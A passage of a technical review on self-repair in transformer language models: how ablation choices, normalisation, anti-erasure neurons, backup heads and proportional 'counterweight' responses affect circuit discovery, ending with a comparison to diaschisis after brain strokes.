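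A similar division takes place inside every attention head, where the softmax function makes the attention weights add up to 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls the resulting effect attention self-repair. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.45 to each of two words that carry the same information, and 0.10 to the rest of the text. If an experimenter blocks one of the two words, the remaining weights grow until they add up to 1 again, and the other word's weight rises to about 0.82. The head's output hardly changes, so both words appear unimportant in a test that adjusts one attention score at a time.

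### Neurons that stop cancelling

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to anti-erasure, in which the last MLP layer cancels less of earlier components' output after an ablation. McGrath and colleagues had already seen this effect in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda showed that a few neurons can account for much of it.

They ablated L10H11 in Pythia-160M, a head whose output the last MLP layer reads, and selected the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most. For each token they found the neuron whose direct effect had risen the most. This neuron's direct effect was typically negative before the ablation and less negative afterwards, so it contributed to the repair by opposing the right token less, as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small do. The MLP layer as a whole almost always favoured the right token, so measuring only the layer's total effect would not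 have revealed this opposition.

This way of choosing neurons favours those that started low, since they have the most room to rise. However, most of the selected neurons stayed below zero, whereas chance fluctuation alone would tend to leave them above it.

The same pattern appeared in three other models. In Llama-7B, the researchers removed the head L30H8 and examined the tokens where it had its largest direct effect. On more than 40% of them, one of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer made up for at least a tenth of the lost effect.

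Adding up the leading neurons exaggerates their importance, because other neurons change in the opposite direction. In the models that Rushing and Nanda examined, about 60% of the neurons in the last layer barely changed after an ablation. The rest changed a little, and many of these small changes cancelled one another. In Llama-7B, only the top repairing neuron typically had a negative direct effect in the intact model, so anti-erasure is only one part of what the layer does.

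The neurons responsible also differ from one text to another. The researchers removed L10H11 and listed the ten neurons that repaired the most at each token. No neuron was on the list for more than 16% of the tokens. They suggest a link to suppression neurons, each of which lowers the scores of a group of related tokens. If so, the neurons that compensate for an ablation would depend on which words the model is about to predict.

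### How the substitute distorts the result

Much of this depends on what the experimenter substitutes for the head's output. Zero ablation tends to disturb the normalisation most, because it removes what the head adds to every text as well as what it adds to this one. Removing a certain last-layer head of Pythia-160M in this way shortened the stream by about 5%. If the same shortening occurred in the earlier example, where the logit was 15 and the head's direct effect was 0.5, the new logit would be 14.5/0.95, or about 15.26, and the head would appear to have been working against the answer. Rushing and Nanda found such increases under zero ablation, on tokens where the head had supported the right answer. But for one head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, all three substitutes changed the scale by similar amounts.

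The choice between replacing a head's output with zeros and replacing it with its mean matters less when the head is essential to a task. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads that Llama-3.1-8B needs for school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means, a difference smaller than the variation between random samples of the questions.

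The choice of substitute matters much more when a test keeps only a circuit and replaces everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), removing the components that matter for a prediction gave results within seven points of each other across the three substitutes. Keeping those components and replacing the rest preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled outputs. The higher rate with zeros is misleading, because zeroing also deletes the components that oppose the answer, so the answer's logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

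An ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that models aren't trained to respond sensibly to such states, so some apparent self-repair may be an uninteresting side effect. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate the problem with a circle. Suppose a network's normal states all lie within a circle of radius r, and an experimenter builds a new state from the horizontal position of one point and the vertical position of another. If the first point is at the far right of the circle and the second is at the top, the new state lies r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. They prove that this kind of mixing eventually leaves the normal region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

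Three common intervention methods produced abnormal states in tests on real models. Some of these states are harmless because the next layer ignores the direction in which they are unusual. Others activate pathways that normal inputs never use, and the output can appear to confirm the experimenter's hypothesis for the wrong reason. Experimenters can't distinguish these cases from the output alone. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) makes the difference testable by adding pathways that have no effect on ordinary prompts, so researchers know in advance which interventions mislead.

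### Testing the remedies

Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation. They also suggest either using path patching or freezing the normalisation, which means reusing the divisor from the intact run.

Gong and colleagues later tested the effect of freezing the normalisation when the name movers of GPT-2 small were removed. They scored every other head by how much more its removal changed the output once the name movers were gone, and checked whether the scores separated the eight known backup heads from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the result was 0.941 without freezing and 0.983 with it. With freezing, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance, while the average increase for the other heads fell to slightly below zero. The backup heads therefore respond to the loss of the name movers, and the rescaling had mostly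 added noise.

Freezing the normalisation during an ablation would hide any function that a neuron performs through the rescaling. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) replaced every normalisation step in GPT-2 models with division by a constant and briefly retrained the models. The models' predictions were nearly as good as before, but they became overconfident. GPT-2 medium has a few "confidence neurons", which adjust how sure the model is by changing the size of the stream. Removing them hurt the original model but made no difference to the version without normalisation.

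The same work compares each head's contribution in the original GPT-2 small, measured with the scale frozen, with the change in the logit when the head's output is subtracted from the final stream and the scale adjusts. The two differed by 49% of the average effect, but were identical in the version without normalisation. Whether the experimenter includes the rescaling therefore changes what counts as a direct effect and as repair.

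Path patching avoids many abnormal states because components off the chosen route keep their normal inputs. But when that route leads straight to the output, as in the search for the name movers, later heads can't compensate, so the experiment doesn't measure how the model would perform without the head.

Li and Janson's optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that changes the model's predictions least, on average, over the prompts of a task. They train this constant while keeping the model's weights fixed. Like a mean, it carries no information about the individual prompt. It can't do more damage than zeros, a mean or a resampled output, because zeros and the mean are also constants, and a resampled output amounts to a constant drawn at random, which on average does no better than the best one. Li and Janson attribute any additional damage from the other methods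 to spoofing, in which the substitute misleads later layers.

They measured the difference for the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The table lists their figures alongside Rushing and Nanda's counts for the last-layer head of Pythia-160M.

| Substitute | Tokens on which the stream shrank (Rushing and Nanda) | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this substitute, median component (Li and Janson) |
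|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 100% | 11.1% |
| Mean output | 98.75% | 33.0% |
| Output on another text | 90.66% | 17.7% |

For a typical component, the replacement value itself causes about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation and two thirds of the damage from mean ablation. Zero ablation disturbs the size of the residual stream most often and harms predictions most. Resampling disturbs the stream's size least often, while mean ablation harms predictions least.

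Optimal ablation also changes how good a known circuit looks. With the other substitutes, search algorithms found circuits that had fewer connections than the hand-made indirect object circuit and whose predictions differed 84–85% less from the full model's. With optimal ablation, the predictions of the best circuit of the same size differed only 29% less. Li and Janson conclude that the older methods made the hand-made circuit look worse than it is.

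Later tests are less clear. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, compared three kinds of ablation using the same fast search method. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the score measures the distance between circuit and model, so lower is better. Counterfactual ablation scored 0.03, mean ablation 0.29 and optimal ablation 0.30, against 0.75 for random circuits. The researchers expected counterfactual ablation to do best because the benchmark uses counterfactual outputs to evaluate circuits. On a small model with a built-in circuit, where they could check the answer directly, counterfactual ablation did worst. It scored 0.73, against 0.78 for mean ablation and 0.77 for optimal ablation, with higher being better. Li and Janson had trained the constants for optimal ablation together with the circuit, but *MIB* trained them separately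 because the full procedure takes too much computation on larger models.

None of these tests shows a clear advantage of optimal ablation over mean ablation for finding circuits. Choosing a better replacement constant also doesn't stop self-repair, because a neuron that cancels part of a head's output still has less to cancel when a constant replaces that output.

### The iterative inference hypothesis

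Normalisation and anti-erasure don't explain why a head that did little before the ablation should start doing another head's work. Rushing and Nanda suggest an answer based on the iterative inference hypothesis, which earlier researchers had proposed for other deep networks. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction, which each layer refines to reduce its error, so many components can do similar work at different depths.

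Self-repair then follows almost automatically. Suppose an early component writes a signal that a name needs copying. The first head that can copy the name does so and writes a second signal that the name has been copied. If an experimenter removes this head, the second signal never appears, and a later head that can also copy names copies the name instead.

Some of their evidence comes from heads that respond to their own output. They ran a model, added one head's output to its input, and ran the model again. In GPT-2 medium, the head L21H1 then contributed less, and its contribution kept falling as they scaled up the added output. The hypothesis predicts this if the output includes a signal that the job is done. Other heads contributed more when they received their own output, which the hypothesis doesn't explain.

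The backup name movers also fit, since they sometimes copy names on general text without any ablation and so are not only backups. When the researchers gave them the residual stream that the ordinary name movers read, the backup heads also began copying names on the indirect object task. However, this change of input is equivalent to zero-ablating every layer in between, so the result is open to the objections about abnormal states.

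Rushing and Nanda also give evidence against the hypothesis. They had the impression that induction heads, and heads that attend to the previous word, are not repaired. Some work may be so basic that the model always leaves it to particular heads. Other work, such as that of the S-inhibition heads, depends on a chain of earlier steps that would be hard to repeat in several layers. Gong and colleagues have since weakened the first point a little. They removed groups of heads, including induction heads and S-inhibition heads, and measured how much of the performance that was left depended on each remaining head's response. The heads their method picked out tended to be the ones that carried the repair, though the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect.

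*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) lists self-repair among the evidence for iterative inference. This is circular if the hypothesis is also meant to explain self-repair, so it needs support from unablated models. Patrawala and colleagues provide some by studying neighbouring layers that partly cancel each other. They interpret this pattern as "propose and reject", in which one layer writes candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. The pattern is absent early in training and strengthens as training continues. When the researchers scaled one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Ablating the first layer would therefore also remove much of the correction, which would look like repair. This can't fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 shows self-repair but lacks the pattern.

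Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied recovery from damaged input, which they treat as related to self-repair but distinct from it because the network itself is intact. They trained small transformers without MLP layers on clean number sequences only, and the models still often predicted the right number after the researchers deleted or replaced part of a sequence. Removing four, six or even all eight heads of any single layer barely affected this ability on average, as one would expect if several layers can make the same correction.

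### Does self-repair undermine circuit discovery?

Many methods for finding circuits remove one component at a time and keep those whose removal does the most harm. Rushing and Nanda argue that these methods mostly still work despite self-repair, because researchers only need to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, and a few components matter far more than the rest. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2.0 on the logit and the model repairs 70% of the loss when the head is removed. The logit still falls by 0.6, which stands out if most heads have effects below 0.05.

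The argument holds for large effects and moderate repair. It is weaker for heads with mid-sized effects, because repair is uneven. If two heads each have a direct effect of 0.5, the model may repair 20% of one and 95% of the other, and a cut-off of 0.1 would keep the first and drop the second. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge this, and also that repair may be complete on narrow sets of prompts. Researchers usually look for circuits on such sets, including the indirect object prompts.

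Measuring components separately can also fail to identify a circuit that works as a whole. Mueller and colleagues tested a method that ablates a network's connections one at a time and keeps the most important. On the indirect object task, the resulting circuit came close to the full model's behaviour in GPT-2 small, scoring 0.02 (lower is closer), but in a Qwen model it scored 0.49, against 0.72 for random circuits. They used fewer examples for this slow method, which may explain part of the failure, but they also point out that separate ablations may not predict the effect of removing many connections together.

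Removing heads one at a time can also miss the backup heads that do the repairing. Rushing and Nanda's argument concerns a head whose removal still has some effect. Removing a backup head may have none, because the head it could replace is still working. When Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each one alone, the ranking scored 0.603 at finding the eight known backups, little better than guessing. They also prove that, in the extreme case, a backup that does nothing until another head fails can look identical to a useless head, whether the experimenter examines its output, its gradient or the effect of removing it from the intact model.

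## Weakening a component by degrees instead of removing it

Researchers explain what later components do after an ablation in two ways. Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups, which do little while the main component works and become active when it fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later components already respond to the main component in the intact model, and that the ablation only removes what they were responding to, without activating anything.

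Removing a component completely cannot show whether a later head compensates like a switch or in proportion to the damage, because it gives only two measurements, one with the component and one without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a later head adds 0.1 to the correct answer's logit in the intact model and 0.5 after the removal. If the head works like a switch, its contribution stays at 0.1 as the component weakens, then jumps to 0.5 once the component's signal falls below some level. If it responds in proportion, its contribution rises steadily and reaches 0.3 when the component is at half strength.

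### A scale from the intact answer to the opposite one

To measure partial weakening, Ahmad and colleagues needed a signal they could turn down smoothly. They used prompts that ask whether a statement is true or false. They took about 1,200 true facts and made a false version of each by swapping one detail for another of the same type. For example, "The capital of France is Paris" could become "The capital of France is Rome". They scored a model by the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus that of the words for the wrong one. They kept only the pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs for each of four models. The models have seven to nine billion parameters and come from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families.

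In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, account for more than half of this score. In the Llama model, the core is a single neuron in layer 18. Replacing its activation with the one it has on the twin prompt cuts the score, summed over both statements of a pair, from 7.78 to 3.67.

They express any change to a core neuron as a dose, written λ. If m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the twin minus its activation on the prompt itself, a dose of λ sets the neuron to

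a(λ) = m − (λ/2) × Δ

Suppose the neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false twin, so that m is 4 and Δ is −4. A dose of +1 gives 6, which leaves the model unchanged. A dose of 0 gives 4, which carries no information about which statement the model is reading. A dose of −1 gives 2, which signals the opposite answer. Ahmad and colleagues tested eight doses between +1 and −7. A dose of −7 would give the neuron in this example an activation of −10.

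The same formula gives the strength of an ordinary ablation. Replacing an activation with the value v is a dose of 2(m − v)/Δ. In the example, zero ablation is a dose of −2, which is stronger than giving the neuron the opposite answer's signal. On another pair, where the activations are 5 and 4, zero ablation is a dose of −9. The size of the disturbance from zero ablation therefore depends on the prompt.

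Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference texts contain as many true statements as false ones. For single pairs whose two activations differed only slightly, it gave doses as large as 5.1 in the data. When resample ablation draws from a balanced set of statements, the replacement comes from a statement of the same kind about half the time, so the dose is near +1 and almost nothing changes. Otherwise it comes from the opposite kind and the dose is near −1.

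This could explain the scatter that led Rushing and Nanda to call repair too noisy for a single mechanism. A regular response will look irregular if the strength of the intervention varies from prompt to prompt without the experimenter knowing. Ahmad and colleagues did not test the explanation on ordinary text, where Rushing and Nanda made their measurements and where most passages have no natural counterpart.

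### A baseline plus a slope

The researchers next measured what later units contribute at each dose. A unit here is a single neuron, or a single direction in which an attention head or MLP layer writes. With the core held at a given dose, they replaced the unit's activation with its activation on the twin prompt and recorded the change in the score. If the score fell, the unit was supporting the right verdict, and if it rose, the unit was opposing it. Both runs have the same dose, so the damage from the weakened core cancels out. The change in score measures the unit's total effect, including its effect through other components.

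Ahmad and colleagues found that, between doses of +1 and −1, the result is close to a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × λ

The baseline comes from information that the unit gets from elsewhere, since the core carries none at a dose of 0. The slope measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. They call a unit with a positive slope a relay, because it passes the core's signal on, and a unit with a negative slope a counterweight. An invented counterweight with a baseline of −0.2 and a slope of −0.6 behaves like this:

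| Dose | Signal from the core | Contribution of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | right answer | −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8 |
| 0 | none | −0.2 |
| −1 | opposite answer | −0.2 + 0.6 = +0.4 |

The unit pushes against the core throughout. Once the core signals "false" about a true statement, pushing against it favours "true", so a unit that used to harm the right answer now helps it. Someone who saw only the top and bottom rows would mistake this for the model recruiting a backup.

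An ordinary ablation that replaces the core's output with the same value on every prompt removes the core's information but can't make it signal the opposite answer. The ablation can therefore end a counterweight's opposition, but any support the counterweight then gives must come from its baseline. In GPT-2 small, the negative head 10.7 began to support "Mary" when Wang and colleagues replaced the name movers' outputs with averages. If the line describes that head, its support came from information about the names that reached it by another route.

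### What the four models showed

Ahmad and colleagues chose the units before running any doses. They used the weights to calculate which words each unit raises or lowers most, and kept the units where those words included one for truth or falsity in any language. Of these 97 units, 16 served as controls because they sit in the same layer as the core or an earlier one, where the core's output can't reach them.

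Of the other 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. All 18 of these units in Llama were counterweights, while Mistral had 11 counterweights and 8 relays. One of the strongest counterweights, a neuron in Gemma that promotes the word "wrong", went from −2.1 in the intact model to +3.9 at the most extreme dose. Of the 13 units that failed the test, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the cut-off.

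The 68 units are those that respond to the core. The test concerned only the slope, so the researchers used new doses to check whether the responses follow a straight line. They fitted the lines at +1, 0 and −1, then used them without refitting to predict the responses at +½ and −½. The typical prediction was off by 9% of the unit's range. The lines accounted for between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variation in the new measurements.

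These models contained the same counterweights before they were trained to follow instructions, so that training did not create them. The final rescaling step does not explain the result either. It accounted for at most 4.5% of the change for three example neurons, whereas Rushing and Nanda attributed to it an average of around 30% of a head's direct effect. Both findings can be right, because deleting an output tends to shorten the residual stream, while replacing it with the twin's value does not necessarily do so.

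### How far the law reaches

The straight line is an approximation. Ahmad and colleagues compared it with two alternatives at doses of +½ and −½. Straight segments joining the neighbouring measurements reduced the misfit about fourfold, and a curve through the three fitted points reduced it about sixfold. The curvature is small, and allowing for it changed the slopes by at most 2.5%. But since the new doses lie between the old ones, predicting them shows only that the response is smooth.

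Beyond −1 the response levels off, and only 10 of the 68 units stay on their lines. The crossings from opposition to support are therefore limited evidence, because 32 of the 53 units whose contribution changed sign did so only beyond −1, where the core neuron has a more extreme value than either statement gives it. Between +1 and −1, where the law holds, many counterweights oppose the verdict less and less but never support it.

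The ratio of 52 to 16 describes only the listed units, because the selection would have excluded any unit that takes over from the core without writing a word for truth or falsity. Ahmad and colleagues also say that their law would not cover a unit that has no connection to the core in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. They call this genuine gating and say their results don't rule it out.

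Averaging could hide switches even among the tested units, because the lines run through averages over hundreds of prompt pairs. If a unit switched on at a dose of +½ for some prompts, 0 for others and −½ for the rest, its average would climb gradually and might look nearly linear. Only the responses on single prompts could rule this out.

Some of the evidence comes from the weights alone. The researchers measured how closely the direction in which the core writes matches the weights through which each later unit reads the residual stream, and compared this match with that of 2,000 randomly drawn units in the same layer. Units with a closer match had steeper slopes, with a rank correlation between 0.55 in Llama and 0.82 in Gemma. The match gives only the relative size of the slope, and an intervention is still needed to tell whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay. The match also correlates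 with the size of a unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it does with the slope, so it may simply identify influential units.

Opposition in the intact model is by itself weak evidence that a component counteracts a particular signal. *Through the Looking Glass* examined tokens that had been candidates for the next word and lost. Thousands of components lowered the score of such a token, but they lowered a random token's score in much the same way. To show that a component responds to the signal, an experimenter has to change the signal and see whether the opposition changes with it. Ahmad and colleagues did this, so their slopes are more informative than a list of components that oppose the answer.

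### The backup heads at partial strength

They repeated the experiment on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already identified the circuit. The core was the pair of name movers 9.6 and 9.9. They used 300 pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in each pair differed in which of two names was the indirect object. Ten heads of the circuit are in later layers and could respond. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The negative head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, seven times that of the backup head 11.2. The slopes of two backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6, were indistinguishable from zero.

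The remaining exception was the other negative head, 11.10, whose contribution fell and then rose again as the core weakened. Much of the core's signal reaches it through 10.7, which was changing at the same time. When the researchers fixed 10.7 along with the core, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope steepened from −0.07 to −0.27. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show more generally that when researchers replace one component's output at a time, the measured effect also depends on the state of other components. In this circuit, that makes some heads look unimportant or more important than they are.

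Gong and colleagues, who hold the opposing view, also weakened the name movers gradually. They reduced the output of all three in steps of a quarter and measured how the backup heads changed. The gap is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one.

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Gap | Size of the backup heads' output, relative to the intact model | Further loss in the gap when a backup head is ablated |
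|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 | 1.00 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 1.04 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 1.08 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.40 | 1.11 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.36 | 1.15 | 0.104 |

The backup heads become more important by about the same amount at every step, and no threshold appears. Randomly chosen heads hardly change in size. So although Gong and colleagues call the backups dormant, their measurements look like the proportional response that Ahmad and colleagues describe. The caution about averages applies here too, because each figure combines eight heads and many prompts.

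Together, the eight backup heads added 0.57 to the gap in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers were removed. They already supported the answer before the removal, which also counts against describing them as standing opposition. Ahmad and colleagues count a head as a counterweight if its slope is negative, and this includes a head that always supports "Mary" but supports it more as the name movers weaken. For example, a head with an invented baseline of 0.15 and a slope of −0.08 would contribute 0.07 at a dose of +1, 0.15 at 0 and 0.23 at −1, supporting the answer at all three doses. Ahmad and colleagues' own list for the true/false task includes such cases, among them a direction in a Mistral attention head that adds about 0.22 to the right verdict in the intact model and more when the core weakens.

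The word "counterweight" therefore covers two arrangements. Head 10.7 lowers the right answer's score, and lowers it less when the name movers are weak. Most of the backups raise the score a little, and the name movers' output keeps them from raising it more. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that the name movers' output turns the backups' attention away from "Mary".

Both arrangements contribute to the repair. According to Gong and colleagues, the name movers added 2.52 to the gap before their removal. Afterwards the backups' contribution rose by 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads, including the two negative ones, rose by 1.17, from −0.77 to +0.39. Each group made up for a little under half of the loss. To check that the backups' response mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their normal outputs. The gap fell by a further 0.57,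 which suggests that the backups' growth influences the answer.

The studies disagree about head 10.6. Gong and colleagues cite it as an example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when they remove the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable response in the same head. Heads in the same layer don't read one another's output, so 10.6 can react only to the two name movers in layer 9, and both groups altered those. The discrepancy must therefore come from the method. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and measured a direct effect, while Ahmad and colleagues exchanged their signal and measured a total effect. When Ahmad and colleagues instead used the reference from their true/false experiment for the exchanged values, all ten heads had reliable slopes, so which heads count as responsive depends partly on such choices.

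### Layers that correct their neighbours

The experiments so far measure responses to a disturbance. In five of seven model families, Patrawala and colleagues found partial cancellation between neighbouring layers without any disturbance. They averaged their measurements over about 100,000 tokens of encyclopedia text, including several languages and computer code. The cancellation was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers.

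They also traced when the pattern forms, using published copies of three OLMo models saved at several stages of training. In the seven-billion-parameter model, the pattern was missing after 5% of training. By 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, it had appeared between neighbouring layers in the middle of the network, then strengthened and spread until training ended. The pattern therefore doesn't come from the transformer's design alone, or from the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

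Neighbouring layers might oppose each other only because both respond to something earlier in the network. To test for a direct link, the researchers multiplied one layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.1, and measured how strongly the next layer's output pointed against the original contribution. The opposition grew almost in proportion to the factor, but faded when they amplified the layer much further. A whole layer, like a single counterweight component, therefore responds to the strength of its input and levels off at extreme values.

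When a layer was removed completely (a factor of 0), the next layer often went further and wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution. Suppose a layer normally adds 10 along some direction and the next subtracts 2. If the next layer only corrected in proportion, it would add 0 once the earlier layer was gone. If it added 1, it would be supplying some of what was missing. Patrawala and colleagues saw this most clearly in early layers and note that it agrees with earlier reports of self-repair. They also warn that removing a whole layer creates states that never occur in training, and that this boost may be unrelated to the normal correction.

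The correction is selective. For 50 pairs of layers in which it occurred, the researchers took the strongest directions in the earlier layer's output and calculated how the next layer would respond to a small increase in each. The next layer would almost completely cancel many of the increases and reinforce a smaller group by about half. In pairs without the correction, most directions passed through almost unchanged.

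GPT-2 has backup heads but lacks this pattern, so self-repair doesn't require correction between neighbouring layers. However, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one layer after the name movers 9.6 and 9.9, does oppose a signal in the intact model. Its role is narrow, since it acts on words that the model is about to repeat, and a similarity averaged over whole layers and ordinary text could easily miss it.

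Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the pattern may be absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models because both contain dropout. Wang and colleagues had earlier suggested that dropout gave GPT-2 its backup heads. If both guesses are right, dropout encourages one kind of compensation and discourages another. Neither group trained matched models with and without dropout.

Correction between neighbours also can't account for compensation over longer distances. In the Chinchilla experiment, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20, two layers later, contribute more. Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic opposition between layers further apart than neighbours. The counterweights in the true/false task can act over such distances, since the Gemma neuron that promotes "wrong" is in layer 38, five layers after the nearer of the two core neurons.

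### Which explanation the evidence favours

The evidence favours standing opposition for the neurons that oppose a true or false verdict and for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. These components work against a signal in the intact model, and their opposition shrinks as the signal does. The results of Patrawala and colleagues support the same explanation for whole layers in five model families, though the boost after complete removal may be an exception.

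The backup heads of GPT-2 small fit neither explanation exactly. They carry part of the repair, as Gong and colleagues maintain, but they already contribute before the damage, and their contribution grows without a visible threshold. How much the name movers suppress them depends on how strongly the name movers are working.

None of these studies found a component that did nothing until another failed, but their designs were not well suited to finding one. Ahmad and colleagues chose units by the words the units write, and Patrawala and colleagues averaged over whole layers. Gong and colleagues searched for components by their response to damage, but varied the strength of the damage only for heads they had already identified. A search would have a better chance if it ranked components by their response to a removal, then weakened the main component step by step on single prompts.

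## Observing patients after a stroke

A neurologist usually first sees a patient after the brain has been damaged, when healthy areas may already have stopped working or begun to compensate. Physicians knew of both possibilities long before they could scan a living brain. In 1861 the American physician John Call Dalton reported that pigeons with injuries to the cerebellum lost their coordination and later regained it. He thought the rest of the cerebellum had either taken over the injured part's work or stopped working for a while and then resumed (Finger, Koehler and Jagella, 2004, *The Monakow Concept of Diaschisis*).

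### Von Monakow's prediction

The Zurich neurologist Constantin von Monakow proposed that a brain lesion can temporarily stop intact areas from working normally. He introduced the word "diaschisis" for this in 1902 and refined the concept until 1914, when he published the definition that later authors usually quote. In his view, areas that cooperate on a task form a unit. When a lesion destroys one of them, its nerve fibres stop carrying signals, and the intact areas they lead to can no longer respond normally. He called this a "functional standstill" and distinguished it from swelling, pressure and disturbed circulation, which also follow a brain injury but have more general effects.

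The theory explained some puzzling cases of aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. In most right-handed people, language depends mainly on the left hemisphere, yet damage to the right sometimes disturbs their speech for a while. Von Monakow proposed that such a lesion silences the mirror-image area on the left through the fibres that join the two hemispheres.

He predicted that deficits due to diaschisis would lift, usually within hours or days, as the connected areas became excitable again. He expected this to take longest in old people, and thought much-used circuits would recover before newer ones. This could explain why people who speak several languages usually regain their native language first. A neurologist who wanted to know what the destroyed tissue had done should therefore study only the symptoms that remained. Even those were uncertain evidence, because the connected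 areas would still lack some of their input.

Von Monakow later weakened the prediction by adding that diaschisis can sometimes last indefinitely. Finger and colleagues report that the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber thought this spoiled the theory's elegance. It also made the theory harder to test, since both temporary and lasting deficits now fit it. Researchers would have to measure whether the distant area was working, which they could not do in patients until the second half of the twentieth century.

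### Four kinds of remote effect

In *Diaschisis*, the neurologist Emmanuel Carrera and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi apply the term to changes that a lesion causes directly in distant parts of the brain, that correlate with behaviour and that tend to return to normal. They distinguish four kinds of diaschisis.

| Kind | What changes in undamaged areas | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At rest | An area uses less energy while the patient does nothing in particular | A patient lost his or her memory after a stroke in the thalamus, deep in the brain, and the posterior cingulate cortex used less glucose |
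| Functional | An area responds abnormally to a task or stimulus | After damage to the left putamen, a patient's right cerebellum responded weakly when the right hand moved, though its resting activity was normal |
| Connectional | The activity of two areas becomes more or less closely linked | In eleven patients with right-hemisphere strokes, the link between the left and right parietal cortex weakened along with attention, then recovered |
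| Connectomal | The organisation of the whole network changes | Researchers had mostly simulated this by deleting parts of a map of the brain's connections |

Researchers have since looked for changes across patients' whole brain networks. Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure (2022), in *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis*, describe a study of modularity, the degree to which a network divides into groups that are tightly linked internally and loosely linked to each other. Modularity fell after a stroke and partly recovered over the following year. Patients who recovered language, memory and attention well regained more modularity than those who recovered poorly, but the study found no such relation for movement or vision.

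The modern definition of diaschisis is wider than von Monakow's because it also includes areas that become too active. Some connections normally restrain the areas they reach, and a lesion can remove that restraint. Strong activity in an undamaged area is therefore not enough to show that the area is compensating.

In four patients with strokes in the left frontal lobe, areas with low blood flow at rest still responded normally to a task, so a resting scan alone can't show whether an area has stopped working.

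### How a stroke in the cortex quiets the cerebellum

The best-known remote effect is crossed cerebellar diaschisis. Each half of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, works with the opposite half of the cortex. A stroke in the cortex can affect it as follows:

1. Cells in the cortex normally excite a relay in the brainstem, the pons, which sends signals across to the opposite half of the cerebellum.
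2. The stroke destroys those cells or their fibres.
3. The cerebellar cells receive less excitation and fire less.
4. Because they fire less, they need less oxygen and glucose, and their blood flow falls.

A scan then shows reduced activity in one half of the cerebellum. The stroke can't have directly deprived that tissue of blood, because other arteries supply it. The change in blood flow also understates the drop in activity, since in animals with strokes in the cortex, the firing of distant cells fell by more than blood flow did.

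The cerebellum sends signals back to the cortex through the thalamus. Sheng, Jia and Naeije (2026), in *Diaschisis as Cerebello-Cortical Loop Dysfunction in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, propose that a disturbance can spread around this loop, which would help explain why patients with similar strokes recover so differently. They cite experiments on ageing in which the main output cells of the cerebellar cortex fired less without dying. Movement got worse, then improved when the researchers restored the firing. These experiments show that reduced firing can be harmful by itself, but they did not involve strokes.

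A stroke can also upset the balance between excitation and inhibition in cortical cells. According to Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure, nearly all long-range connections in the human cortex are excitatory, so a stroke deprives distant areas mainly of excitation. They propose that the affected cells then adjust their connections over weeks to restore the balance, largely by weakening inhibition. In one study, patients had brain scans one and three months after a stroke. The availability of a receptor for the main inhibitory transmitter fell in the undamaged hemisphere, and patients with a larger fall regained more movement.

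If this is right, the brain actively corrects diaschisis, which von Monakow believed simply wears off. Some studies of rodents support this, having found more excitatory receptors across the cortex after a stroke, but another found no significant change away from the lesion. Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure also locate the mechanism mainly in the cortex and leave its role elsewhere open. The cerebellum's loss of input is therefore much better understood than its recovery.

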